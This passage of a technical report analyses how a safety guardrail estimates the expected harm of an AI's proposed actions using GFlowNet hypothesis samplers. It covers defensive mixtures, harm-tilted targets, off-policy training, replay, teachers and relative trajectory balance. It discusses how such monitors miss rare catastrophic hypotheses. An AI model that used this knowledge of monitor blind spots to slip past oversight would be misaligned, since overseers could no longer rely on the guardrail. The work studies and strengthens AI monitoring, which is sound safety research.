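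Because the weights are limited, the variance of a self-normalised estimate is, for large samples, at most 1/λ times the variance from sampling p directly. Hesterberg points out that this holds for every quantity estimated from the same draws, so a proposal designed for one quantity can't make the estimates of others much worse. A guardrail can therefore use draws tilted for heating the tank to estimate the harm of flushing it, with at most twice the variance of plain posterior draws if λ is 0.5.

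He tested the method on a standard bell curve, estimating the probability of a value above 2.326, which is 1 percent, and the mean of the whole distribution. Each estimate used 40 draws, and he repeated each experiment 2,000 times. The tilted proposal was a bell curve centred on 2.326. The table gives the mean squared errors, with those for the probability in squared percentage points.

| Source of draws | Tail probability, self-normalised | Tail probability, not normalised | Mean, self-normalised |
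|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 2.475 | 2.475 | 0.025 |
| Tilted only | 4.14 | 0.068 | 0.68 |
| 10% original, 90% tilted | 0.240 | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| 50% original, 50% tilted | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.032 |

The self-normalised columns matter more for a guardrail, which can usually compute the posterior only up to a constant. In those columns, tilting alone gave a larger error than not tilting, even for the tail probability it was meant to improve. Replacing a tenth of the tilted draws with ordinary ones cut the error in that probability by a factor of 17. Hesterberg generally used a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values for harder problems or when many quantities must be estimated. He found that the exact value mattered little unless it was close to zero.

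An even mixture works well for a guardrail that estimates average harm with self-normalised weights. The best proposal here is proportional to p × |h − Z|, and the even mixture is proportional to p × (h + Z). The two are nearly the same wherever h is much larger or much smaller than Z. In the five-hypothesis example, the even mixture has a typical error of 0.00272 over 100 draws, just above the minimum of 0.00266 and about half the error of the tilted target alone.

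This is not a lucky feature of the example. With n draws from proposal m, the variance for large n is

(1/n) Σ p² (h − Z)² / m = (2Z/n) Σ p (h − Z)² / (h + Z)

Because |h − Z| is never more than h + Z, the last sum is at most the posterior average of |h − Z|, which is at most 2Z. The typical error is therefore at most 2Z/√n, or 20 percent of the true average with 100 draws, however rare the harm is. Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues (2020) derive the same bound for the best self-normalised proposal in *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference*. A guardrail that only looks for the most harmful plausible hypothesis benefits less from ordinary draws, so it can use a smaller λ.

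All these guarantees assume that the program can draw from the true posterior. A guardrail would normally draw from a network trained to imitate it, and if that network never produces D, the mixture no longer guarantees D a minimum probability. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) studies a learned proposal mixed with a fixed distribution that can produce every outcome. Its error bound includes two terms, a measure of the learning error divided by the fixed component's share, δ, and δ/(1 − δ). As δ grows, the first term falls and the second rises. If the learning error measures 0.01, their sum is smallest at a share of 9 percent, and if it measures 0.25, at a third. For causal graphs, the fixed component could be a simple program that adds arrows at random. It could produce graphs that both networks miss, but in a large space it would seldom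 draw a plausible one.

### Adding a constant to the harm score

Adding a small constant ε to the harm score, one of the usual remedies for scores of zero, also produces a mixture. The new target is proportional to p × (h + ε), which sums to Z + ε over all hypotheses. Since p × h equals Z × q, dividing by the sum gives

p(θ) (h(θ) + ε) / (Z + ε) = [ε / (Z + ε)] p(θ) + [Z / (Z + ε)] q(θ)

The posterior's weight λ is therefore ε/(Z + ε). In the example, Z is 0.0153, so setting ε to 0.0153 gives an even mixture. Setting ε to 0.1 makes the target 87 percent plain posterior, even though 0.1 is small compared with scores of 0.6 and 0.9.

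The same constant ε gives different mixtures for different actions because the average harm Z depends on the action. With ε = 0.0153, the posterior's weight is 50 percent for heating the tank, 27 percent for flushing it with cold water (Z = 0.041) and 3 percent for an action with an average harm of 0.5. The posterior's weight is largest when harm is rare. In the earlier example, hypothesis F has a posterior of one in a million and makes harm certain, so Z is about one in a million and the posterior's weight is 99.99 percent. Finding F then takes about 45,000 draws, compared with five under an even mixture.

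Whether this matters depends on the guardrail's decision rule. If the guardrail blocks actions with an average harm above 0.005, it will allow an action with an average of one in a million, so failing to draw F doesn't change the decision. Setting ε equal to the threshold is sensible for such a guardrail, because the tilted target and the plain posterior then get equal weight for borderline actions, where accuracy is most valuable. A guardrail that bases its decision on the worst plausible hypothesis may require the sampler to find F, and an ε chosen without regard to Z can be far too large for that.

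To keep λ fixed, the designer has to set ε to λZ/(1 − λ), which requires knowing Z. Rainforth and colleagues identify this as a general obstacle to using one proposal for both the posterior and the posterior times a function, because the relative scale of the two depends on the function's unknown average under the posterior.

A rough estimate of Z is often enough, because an error in the estimate changes only the weights of the two components. If the estimate is a tenth of the true value, an intended λ of 0.5 becomes 0.09, and if it is ten times the true value, λ becomes 0.91. A sampler that has missed a catastrophic mode will usually underestimate Z, which helps because it makes ε smaller and tilts the target more strongly towards harm. In the earlier example, where the sampler missed D and E and estimated Z as 0.0107, λ would be 0.41 instead of 0.5.

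ε can also vary from one hypothesis to another. A designer who distrusts the scorer on chemical reactions but trusts it on mechanical failures could use a larger constant for the former, so that hypotheses about reactions rely less on their scores.

### One network for the mixture

The simplest implementation trains a single GFlowNet with prior × likelihood × (h + ε) as its reward. It has only one total to learn, and the guardrail draws from one network. If the network has learned its target, weighting each draw by 1/(h + ε) and normalising recovers the posterior. However, changing λ means retraining, and keeping λ fixed requires estimating Z for every action. Errors are also hard to isolate, because the same parameters represent ordinary and catastrophic hypotheses.

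A more flexible design is a conditional GFlowNet that takes the strength of the tilt as an input. Its main precedent is the preference-conditioned network of Jain and colleagues, which takes a set of reward weights as input and is trained on a new random set at each step. On a 32 × 32 grid with three rewards, the network captured all the modes with an average error of about 0.0001, compared with an average cell probability of about 0.001.

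If the two rewards are the posterior and the posterior times the harm score, their weighted sum is the mixture target. Neither reward favours a hypothesis that the data rule out, whereas the sum of the posterior and the bare harm score can. But in the example, the posterior's total is 65 times the tilted reward's, so equal weights produce a mixture that is 98.5 percent posterior. An even mixture needs a weight of 0.015 on the posterior. If training samples that weight uniformly between 0 and 1, only 1.5 percent of the steps use a target that is mostly tilted. Using the logarithm of ε as the input, and sampling it uniformly, would spread training better.

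*Sample-efficient Multi-objective Molecular Optimization with GFlowNets* (2023) changed how the GFlowNet uses the objective weights by passing them to a second network, called a hypernetwork, which produces the parameters of the GFlowNet's output layers. All weight settings share the layers that represent the partly built molecule. The same arrangement would let a guardrail's sampler keep one representation of hypotheses while changing how strongly it favours harm.

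A sampler conditioned on ε can be checked for consistency, because its correct total is a straight line in ε. If W is the total of prior times likelihood and Z is the average harm, the total at ε is W × (Z + ε). The slope gives W, and the height at ε = 0 divided by the slope gives Z. If the plot is not straight, the network has learned some settings badly. A straight plot doesn't rule out errors, since a network that misses the same mode at every setting also produces one. Small errors in the totals can also cause larger errors in Z. If the total at ε = 0.1 is 1 percent too high and the total at ε = 1 is correct, the calculated Z is 8.5 percent too high.

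### Two networks with pooled draws

The third approach trains one network on the posterior and another on the tilted target. The guardrail takes a share λ of its draws from the posterior network and the rest from the tilted one. This sets λ without estimating Z. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) notes that taking a set number of draws from each component is at least as good as choosing the component at random for each draw. The posterior doesn't depend on the action, so only the tilted network needs to be conditioned on it. If the tilted network fails on an unfamiliar action, the posterior draws are unaffected.

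Research on GFlowNets has mostly tried to merge the networks into a single step-by-step policy, which is harder. Simply averaging their probabilities at each step gives the wrong distribution. Suppose the posterior network starts a graph with a certain arrow 99 percent of the time and the tilted network does so 1 percent of the time. In an even mixture, a graph that starts with this arrow almost certainly came from the posterior network, so that network's probabilities for the next step should get 99 times as much weight as the tilted network's.

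Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes*, proved that weighting the steps in this way reproduces the mixture exactly. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a partly built object came from each network. They were mainly interested in other ways of combining distributions that start from the mixture. One is the harmonic mean, proportional to p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂), which favours objects that both networks often produce. Another is the contrast, proportional to p₁²/(p₁ + p₂), which favours objects that the first network produces and the second doesn't.

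Neither the harmonic mean of the posterior and the tilted target nor the contrast of the tilted target with the posterior is a good substitute for a mixture in a guardrail. The harmonic mean is proportional to p × h/(h + Z), so it weights all harm scores far above the average about equally, and D gets only 3.7 percent of the draws. The contrast gives D 25.9 percent but A only 0.4 percent, and it gives nothing to hypotheses with a score of zero.

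*Routing by Reaching* removes the need for a classifier. It weights each network's next step by the probability that the network would have reached the current partial object. Some training losses make the network learn this probability directly. With trajectory balance, the program can calculate it by multiplying the ratios of forward to backward probabilities along the path. The result is exact only if training has converged, and errors can compound, so a 5 percent error in the same direction at each of 20 steps becomes a factor of 2.7.

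The paper compared the methods on a 32 × 32 grid, using weighted sums of two to five rewards. The table gives the total absolute error, averaged over 128 sets of weights.

| Method | Two rewards | Five rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the steps without weights | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| Preference-conditioned network | 0.021 | 0.048 |
| Hypernetwork | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Weighting by the probability of reaching the state | 0.003 | 0.003 |

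With two rewards, the combined networks were more accurate than networks trained separately for particular weights. This result favours pooling over conditioning, but it comes from a grid small enough for each network to learn its reward almost perfectly. On molecule design tasks the differences were much smaller, and the conditioned networks sometimes did better. The proof that the combination is exact covers only plain weighted sums, not sums raised to a power.

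Using estimated totals only rescales the reward, and so leaves the distribution unchanged, if every estimate is wrong by the same factor. The paper omits this condition and so understates the importance of the totals. If the weights apply to raw rewards and the tilted network's total is ten times too low, its odds of being chosen are also ten times too low. A guardrail avoids this problem by applying λ directly to the two distributions. It also doesn't need a merged policy, since it only has to choose a network at the start and let that network finish the hypothesis.

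Pooled draws still need correction before the guardrail computes an average. The program can do this without knowing either total, by working with whole trajectories. It gives each draw the weight

R(θ) P_B(trajectory) / [ λ P₁(trajectory) + (1 − λ) P₂(trajectory) ]

Here R is the prior times the likelihood, P_B is the probability of the trajectory under a fixed backward policy, and P₁ and P₂ are its probabilities under the two networks. The estimate is the weighted average of the harm scores. It converges on the correct value even if both networks are inaccurate, as long as at least one of them can produce each trajectory that matters. However, both networks must evaluate every draw.

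Pooling uses all the draws for both the numerator and the denominator of the average, whereas Goliński and colleagues' method uses each network's draws for only one of them. In the 2020 paper, Rainforth and colleagues show that, for large samples, the squared relative errors of the two separate estimates add. Two errors of 10 percent therefore produce one of about 14 percent. A fixed number of draws is best divided in proportion to each network's relative error on a single draw, so a tilted network with three times the relative error of the posterior network should supply three quarters of the draws.

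In a one-dimensional test with hand-built proposals, separate estimates had about a hundredth of the squared error of the best self-normalised sampler. Pooling can still be better when the harm score is nearly constant across plausible hypotheses, because sampling errors then shift the numerator and denominator in the same direction and largely cancel, which they can't do with separate draws. Separate estimates help most when the posterior and the tilted target differ most, as they do when a rare hypothesis accounts for most of the harm.

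Defensive mixing can leave an estimate much less accurate than one from the best single component. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* corrects for this with control variates, which cancel part of the random error by using the fact that each component's probabilities sum to 1. With the best correction, the estimate is at least as good as one made from any single component's share of the draws, however bad the other components are. A guardrail could pool its draws and apply separate corrections to the numerator and the denominator.

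Pooling has also spread to diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. *The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (2024) samples from a mixture of trained models without retraining them, by estimating how probable each model makes the partly finished sample. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such methods usually give each model a single weight. Pooling two hypothesis samplers has the same limitation, because one λ applies to every kind of hypothesis, whereas a single network can use a different ε for each. Mixtures are also used to make training easier, and *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) presents a mixture of samplers as a natural answer to several difficulties in training GFlowNets.

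As Garipov and colleagues note, a mixture can produce anything that at least one of its components can. Using two networks therefore gives a guardrail a second chance to find a catastrophic hypothesis, but the two chances are not independent. If both networks start from the same language model and train on their own samples, they are likely to miss the same unusual explanations, and no value of λ will recover them.

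## Off-policy training and the discovery of catastrophic modes

The target distribution specifies how often the sampler should draw each hypothesis, but in on-policy training the network learns only from its own draws. Off-policy training adds hypotheses from other sources. If the network doesn't yet produce a catastrophic mode, the choice of those sources matters more than λ, the exponents or the harm score.

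### What a sampler learns from its own draws

*GFlowNets and variational inference*, by Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), proves that the average on-policy gradient of the trajectory balance loss, for the forward policy, is exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL divergence. (*Trajectory balance* had already derived a simpler version of this result.) Written over hypotheses instead of trajectories, the reverse KL divergence is

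KL(s ‖ q) = Σ s(θ) log( s(θ) / q(θ) ), summed over all hypotheses θ

where s(θ) is the probability that the sampler draws θ, and q(θ) is the target. The sampler's own probability weights each term, so a hypothesis that it never draws contributes nothing to the sum. For the second tank, suppose the sampler draws A, B and C in the right proportions and never draws D or E. It is missing 30 percent of the target, but its reverse KL divergence is only 0.36. The forward divergence, which weights each term by the target instead, would be infinite.

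Drawing D more often would lower the reverse divergence. But only draws of D contribute to the update that makes D more likely, so the average update is smaller when D's current probability is lower.

A network rarely gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, so the practical problem is how long the sampler takes to draw a rare mode. If it draws a mode with a probability of one in a million, and training consists of 10,000 batches of 16 draws, the expected number of hits is 160,000 × 0.000001 = 0.16, and the chance of at least one is about 15 percent. Doubling the batch size raises that chance to 27 percent. Raising it to 95 percent takes about 3 million draws, or 187,000 batches of 16. As in the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion hypothesis, tilting the target does little to reduce this time.

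The calculation assumes that the probability stays at one in a million during training, but it may well fall. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes how on-policy training, once it has found the easy modes, collects most of its data there and so reinforces them. This happens even if the network gives every hypothesis some probability. Generalisation from similar hypotheses can instead raise the probability. But a single hit produces only one update, which thousands of later updates on other hypotheses may undo.

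### Why the training data can come from elsewhere

The trajectory balance equation must hold for every trajectory and does not depend on where the trajectory came from. Whitammer and colleagues describe the source of the training data as a choice of how much weight to give the error on each trajectory. As long as every trajectory has some weight, the average loss can be zero only if every individual loss is zero, so all such sources lead to the same target.

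Methods that minimise the reverse KL divergence directly can also use outside data, but they must correct for it with importance weights, which can make the training signal very noisy. Whitammer and colleagues compared the approaches by sampling causal graphs from their posterior given 100 observations, a problem close to a guardrail's. They used at most five variables, which allow about 29,000 graphs, so they could compute the exact posterior. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the sampler and the posterior, which is zero when they are identical.

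| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods did about equally well, as the proof predicts. Off-policy trajectory balance was hundreds of times more accurate, in a test where the amount of data was chosen to give the posterior many modes. This is strong evidence for off-policy training on hypotheses of this kind, although a space of 29,000 graphs is small enough that almost any exploration would cover it.

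In a larger space, training ends long before every loss is zero, so which modes the network learns depends on how the losses are weighted. If D's mode supplies one in a thousand training examples, an error of 1 in their log-probabilities (a factor of 2.7 in probability) adds as much to the average loss as an error of 0.03 in all the others. When the network can't correct both errors, correcting D's lowers the loss no more than correcting the others.

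### Random and tempered actions

The cheapest source is a noisier version of the sampler itself. *Thompson sampling for improved exploration in GFlowNets* (2023) describes the two usual forms. In ε-noisy exploration, the program picks a random permitted step with probability ε and otherwise follows the network. In tempering, it flattens the network's probabilities at each step. With a temperature of 2, for example, a step with odds of one in a million gets odds of one in a thousand. (This tempers the steps used to collect training data, whereas the exponents α, β and γ change the target.)

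Both forms help with modes a step or two away from what the sampler already builds, but they are much less useful for distant ones. Suppose ten steps are possible at each point, and a catastrophic hypothesis requires five steps in a row that the network almost never takes. With ε = 0.01, each step has a probability of about 0.001, and the whole sequence about 10⁻¹⁵. With ε = 0.1, the sequence's probability rises to about 10⁻¹⁰, but the noise also disrupts steps that the network had right. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva et al., 2026) makes the same point about networks that have nearly collapsed onto a few modes. Random steps can reach everything in theory, but after such a collapse both the network and the noise give distant modes a negligible probability.

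The noise can be more useful when it is designed for the problem. In a test on a 128 × 128 grid with four distant modes, Whitammer and colleagues lowered the probability of stopping, so that the sampler moved further before it finished an object. Training on these longer trajectories made convergence much faster. In a space of causal graphs, the same change would produce graphs with more arrows, which would help if catastrophic explanations are the more complicated ones.

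### Replaying what the sampler has found

A replay buffer stores hypotheses from earlier in training so that the network can train on a single lucky draw many times. Vemgal, Lau and Precup (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer*, tested one on a four-dimensional grid with 16 modes. Each batch combined 16 new trajectories with 16 from the buffer. When the buffer favoured trajectories with high rewards, the network found all the modes relatively quickly. Using 32 new trajectories and no buffer was worse than using 16.

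They repeated the comparison on a molecule design task with about 10¹⁶ states. Replaying high-reward trajectories again found the most modes, but replaying random ones did almost exactly as well as having no buffer, so the benefit came from choosing which trajectories to replay. The grid result may be too encouraging for a guardrail. The grid's modes lie in a regular pattern near the corners, so a network that learns one can easily generalize to the others, but catastrophic explanations may have much less in common.

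The natural way to rank a harm-tilted sampler's buffer is by p × h, but the buffer can then keep replaying the first catastrophe found in training. Suppose it keeps the 1,000 hypotheses with the highest products, and training finds C's mode first. As the network learns to draw C, it produces more variants with slightly different decomposition temperatures. If each variant of C has a higher product than any variant of E, 1,000 of them fill the buffer, and it discards E when a draw finally produces it. Trajectory balance limits the damage, because replaying C more often does not raise its share of the target. But the repeats use up training steps, and until the network learns E, it draws the other hypotheses too often.

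Ranking by loss reduces this problem because the network already fits the familiar variants of C. Designers could also reserve part of the buffer for each kind of harm, but neither method helps with a mode that no draw has reached.

Storing p and h separately also lets the program rescore the whole buffer for new exponents, as it can when training a temperature-conditional GFlowNet. For a new action, it only has to recompute h. When new observations arrive, it multiplies each stored likelihood by the probability of those observations. The rescored examples need no importance weights, because the trajectory balance loss can be trained on data from any source. The program doesn't need the original trajectories either, since it can use the backward policy to take a finished hypothesis apart and then train on those steps in reverse.

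Rescoring old examples for a new action can recover hypotheses such as B. B has the lowest product of the five when the action is heating the tank, but it accounts for 98 percent of the tilted target when the action is flushing the tank with cold water. An old example of B would then be the most valuable one in the buffer, provided that the buffer hadn't discarded it for its low rank under heating. A buffer that serves many actions should therefore also keep some hypotheses for their plausibility alone.

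### Searching near known hypotheses

Local search starts from a hypothesis the sampler has already drawn and looks for better ones nearby. In *Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023), the sampler undoes the last few steps with the backward policy, rebuilds the object with the forward policy, and continues from the new version if its reward is higher. It repeats this several times and adds both the accepted and the rejected versions to the training data. Local search could thus move from a hypothesis that decomposition starts at 95 °C to one that it starts at 88 °C, under which heating the tank to 90 °C is dangerous.

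Kim, Yun and colleagues tested local search on three RNA sequence design tasks. They scored each network by comparing the rewards of its samples with those expected under its target, with 100 as a perfect score. With trajectory balance, local search raised the scores from 33 to 87, from 22 to 57 and from 33 to 76. It was less reliable with other losses, and on one task it lowered the score of a network trained with subtrajectory balance from 28 to 25.

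These gains come mostly from exploring modes that the sampler has already reached, which the paper describes as the purpose of local search. If every small change to a safe hypothesis makes it less plausible without making it more harmful, a search that accepts only improvements can't get from that hypothesis to a catastrophic mode. The paper also tests a version that sometimes accepts a lower reward, using the standard acceptance rule of Markov chain Monte Carlo. This version can cross shallow gaps between modes, but crossing wide ones still takes many unlikely moves.

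Research on diffusion models has adopted the same combination of replay and local search. *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) improves the stored samples with occasional Markov chain steps and reports that this can prevent a sampler from collapsing onto a few modes. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) adapts the technique to discrete objects, the relevant case for causal graphs. *Data-to-Energy Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) notes that a sampler is very unlikely to explore modes it hasn't discovered, and uses the replay buffer for 80 percent of training in most of its experiments.

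All these methods begin the search with the sampler's own draws. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) instead fills the buffer with samples from a separate search program, then trains the network on a mixture of those samples and its own. It also periodically resets the network, while keeping the buffer and the estimate of log Z, because networks tend to stay biased toward what they learned first. For a guardrail, resetting could reduce the sampler's bias toward the first catastrophe it finds. *Partial GFlowNet* (2026) spreads out the search in another way, by using a planner to confine the sampler to one region of the space at a time before local search begins.

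### Searching where the sampler is uncertain

Thompson sampling, a method from research on bandit problems, directs exploration towards whatever the learner is unsure about. The GFlowNet version gives one network many final layers, each defining its own forward policy. For each trajectory, the algorithm picks one policy at random, follows it to the end, and trains a random subset of the policies on the result. The policies agree where they have seen plenty of data and differ elsewhere, so following one for a whole trajectory leads to places that small random deviations wouldn't reach.

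On sequences of 120 bits with a hidden set of modes, this method found 60 percent more modes than on-policy training, tempering or ε-noisy exploration, and took about 15 percent more computing time. But all the policies share most of the network and learn from overlapping data, so they can all ignore a region that none of them has visited. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) continues this work with networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty.

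### Searching where the sampler is wrong

The trajectory balance loss measures the sampler's error on any trajectory, including ones it would never draw. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, by Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), uses this to train a second GFlowNet, the teacher, whose reward is high where the main sampler, the student, has a large loss. The student trains on a mixture of its own draws and the teacher's. Because the teacher is a network, it can generalise from the errors it was trained on to hypotheses that neither network has drawn, which a replay buffer can't do.

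The teacher's log reward is approximately

log( squared error × w ) + a × log R(θ)

where w is 20 if the student draws the trajectory too rarely and 1 if it draws it too often. The second term favours hypotheses that also have a high reward, and the constant a sets how strongly. Suppose the student draws C 10 percent too often and D a million times too rarely. Without the second term, the teacher's reward is about 0.009 for C and 3,800 for D, so it concentrates on D.

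The main test used grids in which low-reward walls surround the best modes, and a central region with a moderate reward draws the sampler away from them. The table gives the average number of modes found in five runs.

| Training data | 128 × 128 (676 modes) | 256 × 256 (2,601 modes) | 16⁴ (81 modes) | 32⁴ (1,296 modes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 645 | 734 | 7 | 17 |
| With random actions | 555 | 673 | 7 | 24 |
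| With replay ranked by reward | 676 | 2,165 | 39 | 120 |
| With replay ranked by loss | 669 | 2,055 | 16 | 47 |
| With a teacher | 676 | 2,453 | 51 | 247 |

Random actions hardly helped, and they made results worse on the two-dimensional grids. The teacher was the best source throughout, but it still missed four fifths of the modes on the largest grid. Finding a mode is easier than learning to sample it at the right rate. On the largest grid, the total absolute error of the sampled distribution was about 1.70 out of a maximum of 2, both with and without the teacher. On the 256 × 256 grid, the teacher reduced this error from 1.14 to 0.62.

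Replay ranked by reward found more modes than replay ranked by loss on these grids. Replay ranked by loss did better on the largest of four molecule and sequence design tasks, and on a two-dimensional target with 25 separate peaks. On the 25-peak target, a measure that rises when a sampler misses modes, and is ideally zero, was 18.3 for on-policy training, 12.1 for replay ranked by reward, 1.8 for replay ranked by loss and 0.1 with a teacher. Neither ranking is safe for every problem, so a guardrail's buffer could use both.

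The constant a is hard to choose for a guardrail. On the largest grid, raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of modes found from 247 to 86, while on a DNA design task 0.5 was clearly better. The student's log-probabilities can be just as wrong for bad explanations as for D. In the earlier example, there are a million far-fetched hypotheses, each with a product of one in a trillion. If the student's error is the same for all of them and for D, the teacher almost never draws D with a = 0, draws it about 6 percent of the time with a = 0.5, and almost always draws it with a = 1. A guardrail would probably need a larger value of a than the grid experiments suggest.

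Kim, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher can collapse too. In a much larger space, it may sample only a few of the modes that the student misses. They suggest using several teachers.

*Avoid What You Know* criticises this design because errors and rewards are on different scales, so blending them can send the teacher back to hypotheses the student has already learned. Its alternative, Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), trains the second sampler on the reward itself, but only for hypotheses that the main sampler gives less than a set fraction of their proper weight. The second sampler should give all other hypotheses a probability of zero. In several experiments, the fraction was 0.2.

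If the tank's main sampler has learned A, B and C, the second sampler's target is therefore 78 percent D and 22 percent E. ACE also uses the two learned totals to weight the training data, which here gives the second sampler's draws a weight of 30 percent. That weight falls towards zero as the main sampler learns D and E. This addresses the problem of rehearsing the first catastrophe, because a mode leaves the second sampler's target soon after the main sampler learns it.

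Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested ACE on a space of about 10¹³ short peptides. ACE found roughly ten times as many distinct peptides with high predicted antimicrobial activity as the other methods, including adaptive teachers. The researchers also proved that if both samplers have collapsed onto the same set, the average update pushes the second sampler out. That is reassuring, but the update pushes equally toward everything outside the set, and the catastrophic mode may be a tiny part of that.

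Training a second network takes extra compute, and a recent method works without one. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) note in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* that a sampler can lower its average loss either by correcting its errors or by avoiding the trajectories on which it makes them. Standard training omits the second effect from the gradient. Their method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics, adds it with the sign reversed, but only for trajectories that the sampler draws too rarely, because reversing it for all errors would also reinforce trajectories that the sampler already draws too often.

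The extra term grows with the square of the error. If D's probability is too low by a factor of a million, a single draw of D pushes it up about eight times as hard as ordinary training would. The paper reports faster convergence and better exploration than standard trajectory balance, with little extra computation. However, the stronger push applies only once the sampler draws D, so in the earlier calculation the chance of drawing D at least once in 10,000 batches would remain about 15 percent.

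Other recent methods change the loss or the number of samplers. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, by Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026), adds a parameter to the loss that adjusts the balance between the forward and backward policies, and reports up to ten times as many modes on standard benchmarks. *Boosted GFlowNets* trains samplers in sequence, directing each new one to the modes that the earlier ones cover poorly. A guardrail that uses such a sequence can find new catastrophes without retraining the samplers that cover the old ones.

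### Hypotheses from people and language models

All of the methods so far require the program to find its own examples. But a chemical engineer who has read about accidents at other plants may be able to write down hypothesis B immediately. A language model could also propose candidates if asked why heating the tank might cause an explosion.

To train on a supplied hypothesis, the program translates it into a causal graph, removes the arrows one at a time with the backward policy, and uses the reversed sequence as a training trajectory. *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2024) recommends the equivalent procedure for diffusion models when on-policy training may miss modes and good samples are available. A supplied hypothesis that appears once in each of 10,000 batches gets 10,000 updates, compared with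 an expected 0.16 if the sampler has to find it and draws it once in a million times.

The person who supplies a hypothesis doesn't have to judge how likely it is. The program computes its prior, likelihood and harm score as for any other hypothesis, and trajectory balance trains the sampler to draw it at the corresponding rate. A far-fetched suggestion uses some computing time but doesn't distort the target, so it is reasonable to collect many suggestions from accident databases, hazard reviews and several language models.

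The suggested hypotheses can also be used to test the sampler. If the sampler gives one of them a probability far below its target share, the guardrail's designers know that it has missed something, even if the loss on its own draws is close to zero. They should keep some suggestions out of training for this purpose, because the sampler's error on hypotheses it has trained on is a poor guide to its error on those nobody suggested.

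This source can cover modes at any distance from the sampler's current draws, but only if somebody thinks of them. A sampler built from a language model may miss the same explanations as the model that makes the suggestions. The network may also memorise a single supplied hypothesis without learning the variants around it. Local search can help by generating neighbours of the supplied hypothesis. Some explanations may not be expressible at all. For example, if the graphs have no variable for a contaminant in the tank, the program can't represent an accident caused by it.

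### Tilting an existing sampler

The reward prior × likelihood × harm score suits a sampler trained from scratch. If a posterior sampler already exists, designers can instead tilt it. Venkatraman and colleagues introduced a loss for this purpose, relative trajectory balance. With the harm score as the tilt, it is

loss = ( log Z + log P_new(trajectory) − log h(θ) − log P_old(trajectory) )²

where P_old is the probability of the trajectory under the existing sampler and P_new its probability under the tilted one. The loss is zero when Z × P_new = h × P_old. Summing over all the trajectories that end in θ shows that the new sampler then draws θ with a probability proportional to the old sampler's probability times h(θ). *Solving Bayesian inverse problems with diffusion priors and off-policy RL* (2025) writes the same method as ordinary trajectory balance, with the existing sampler's distribution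 as part of the reward.

The program never has to compute the prior or the likelihood, and it can start the new network as a copy of the old one. This is especially convenient if the sampler is a language model that writes hypotheses as text, since an explicit posterior may not exist. In one experiment, Venkatraman and colleagues tilted a language model to write the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story, using the probability of the last sentence as the tilt. The task resembles explaining an outcome. The tilted model scored 0.156 for similarity to the original sentences, compared with 0.092 for the untilted model and 0.182 for a model trained directly on 50,000 stories, fifty times as many as the tilted model used.

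However, the existing sampler takes the place of the posterior, so the new sampler misses the same modes. Suppose the old sampler draws D once in a million times instead of the correct four times in a thousand. Tilting raises D's share to only about 0.008 percent. A guardrail would need about 39,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding D, compared with 12 under the correct target. If the old sampler never draws D, tilting leaves D's share at zero.

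Off-policy training can't repair this, because the error is in the target. Suppose an engineer supplies D as a training example. A sampler trained on prior × likelihood × harm score learns to draw D 23.5 percent of the time. Relative trajectory balance trains it towards 0.008 percent, and more examples would only make it reproduce that wrong share more accurately.

The best-known illustration of relative trajectory balance does not test this weakness, because the original sampler already covered all the target modes. Venkatraman and colleagues started with a sampler for 25 separate modes and tilted it towards nine of them. The new sampler reproduced the nine well, while reinforcement learning methods did not. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* that the loss matches that of a 2018 reinforcement learning method up to a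 constant factor. They traced the competing method's poor results to a mistake in its reward, and with the reward corrected it did equally well. When either method trains only on its own draws, it has the usual difficulty with modes that it doesn't draw.

The choice between the two approaches depends on whether the program can compute the prior and the likelihood. If it can, the safer design starts quickly from a copy of the existing network but trains it with ordinary trajectory balance on the explicit reward, so that supplied hypotheses can correct its omissions. If it can't, as may be the case for a fine-tuned language model, designers have to look for modes that the original sampler misses before they tilt it. LawZero's short-term plan to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses could lead to the second situation.

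## What experiments show about which modes are found

A limited search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no experiment that trained a hypothesis sampler on posterior times harm and then counted the catastrophic modes in its draws. Such an experiment may exist under another name, because the field has no settled term for this target. The available evidence comes from studies that share part of this set-up.

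Goliński and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained a sampler on the posterior times a function of interest. They measured the relative squared error of the final average and did not count the modes found. An estimate of zero has an error of exactly 1 on this scale, so it was clear when the posterior-only sampler never reached the tail. A smaller omission would barely change the error. If a sampler for the second tank missed only hypothesis E, the estimated average harm would be 6.5 percent too low, a relative squared error of 0.004. The tail test also had just one region to find, and the main results are medians over 100 queries, which give little information about the queries where a sampler does worst.

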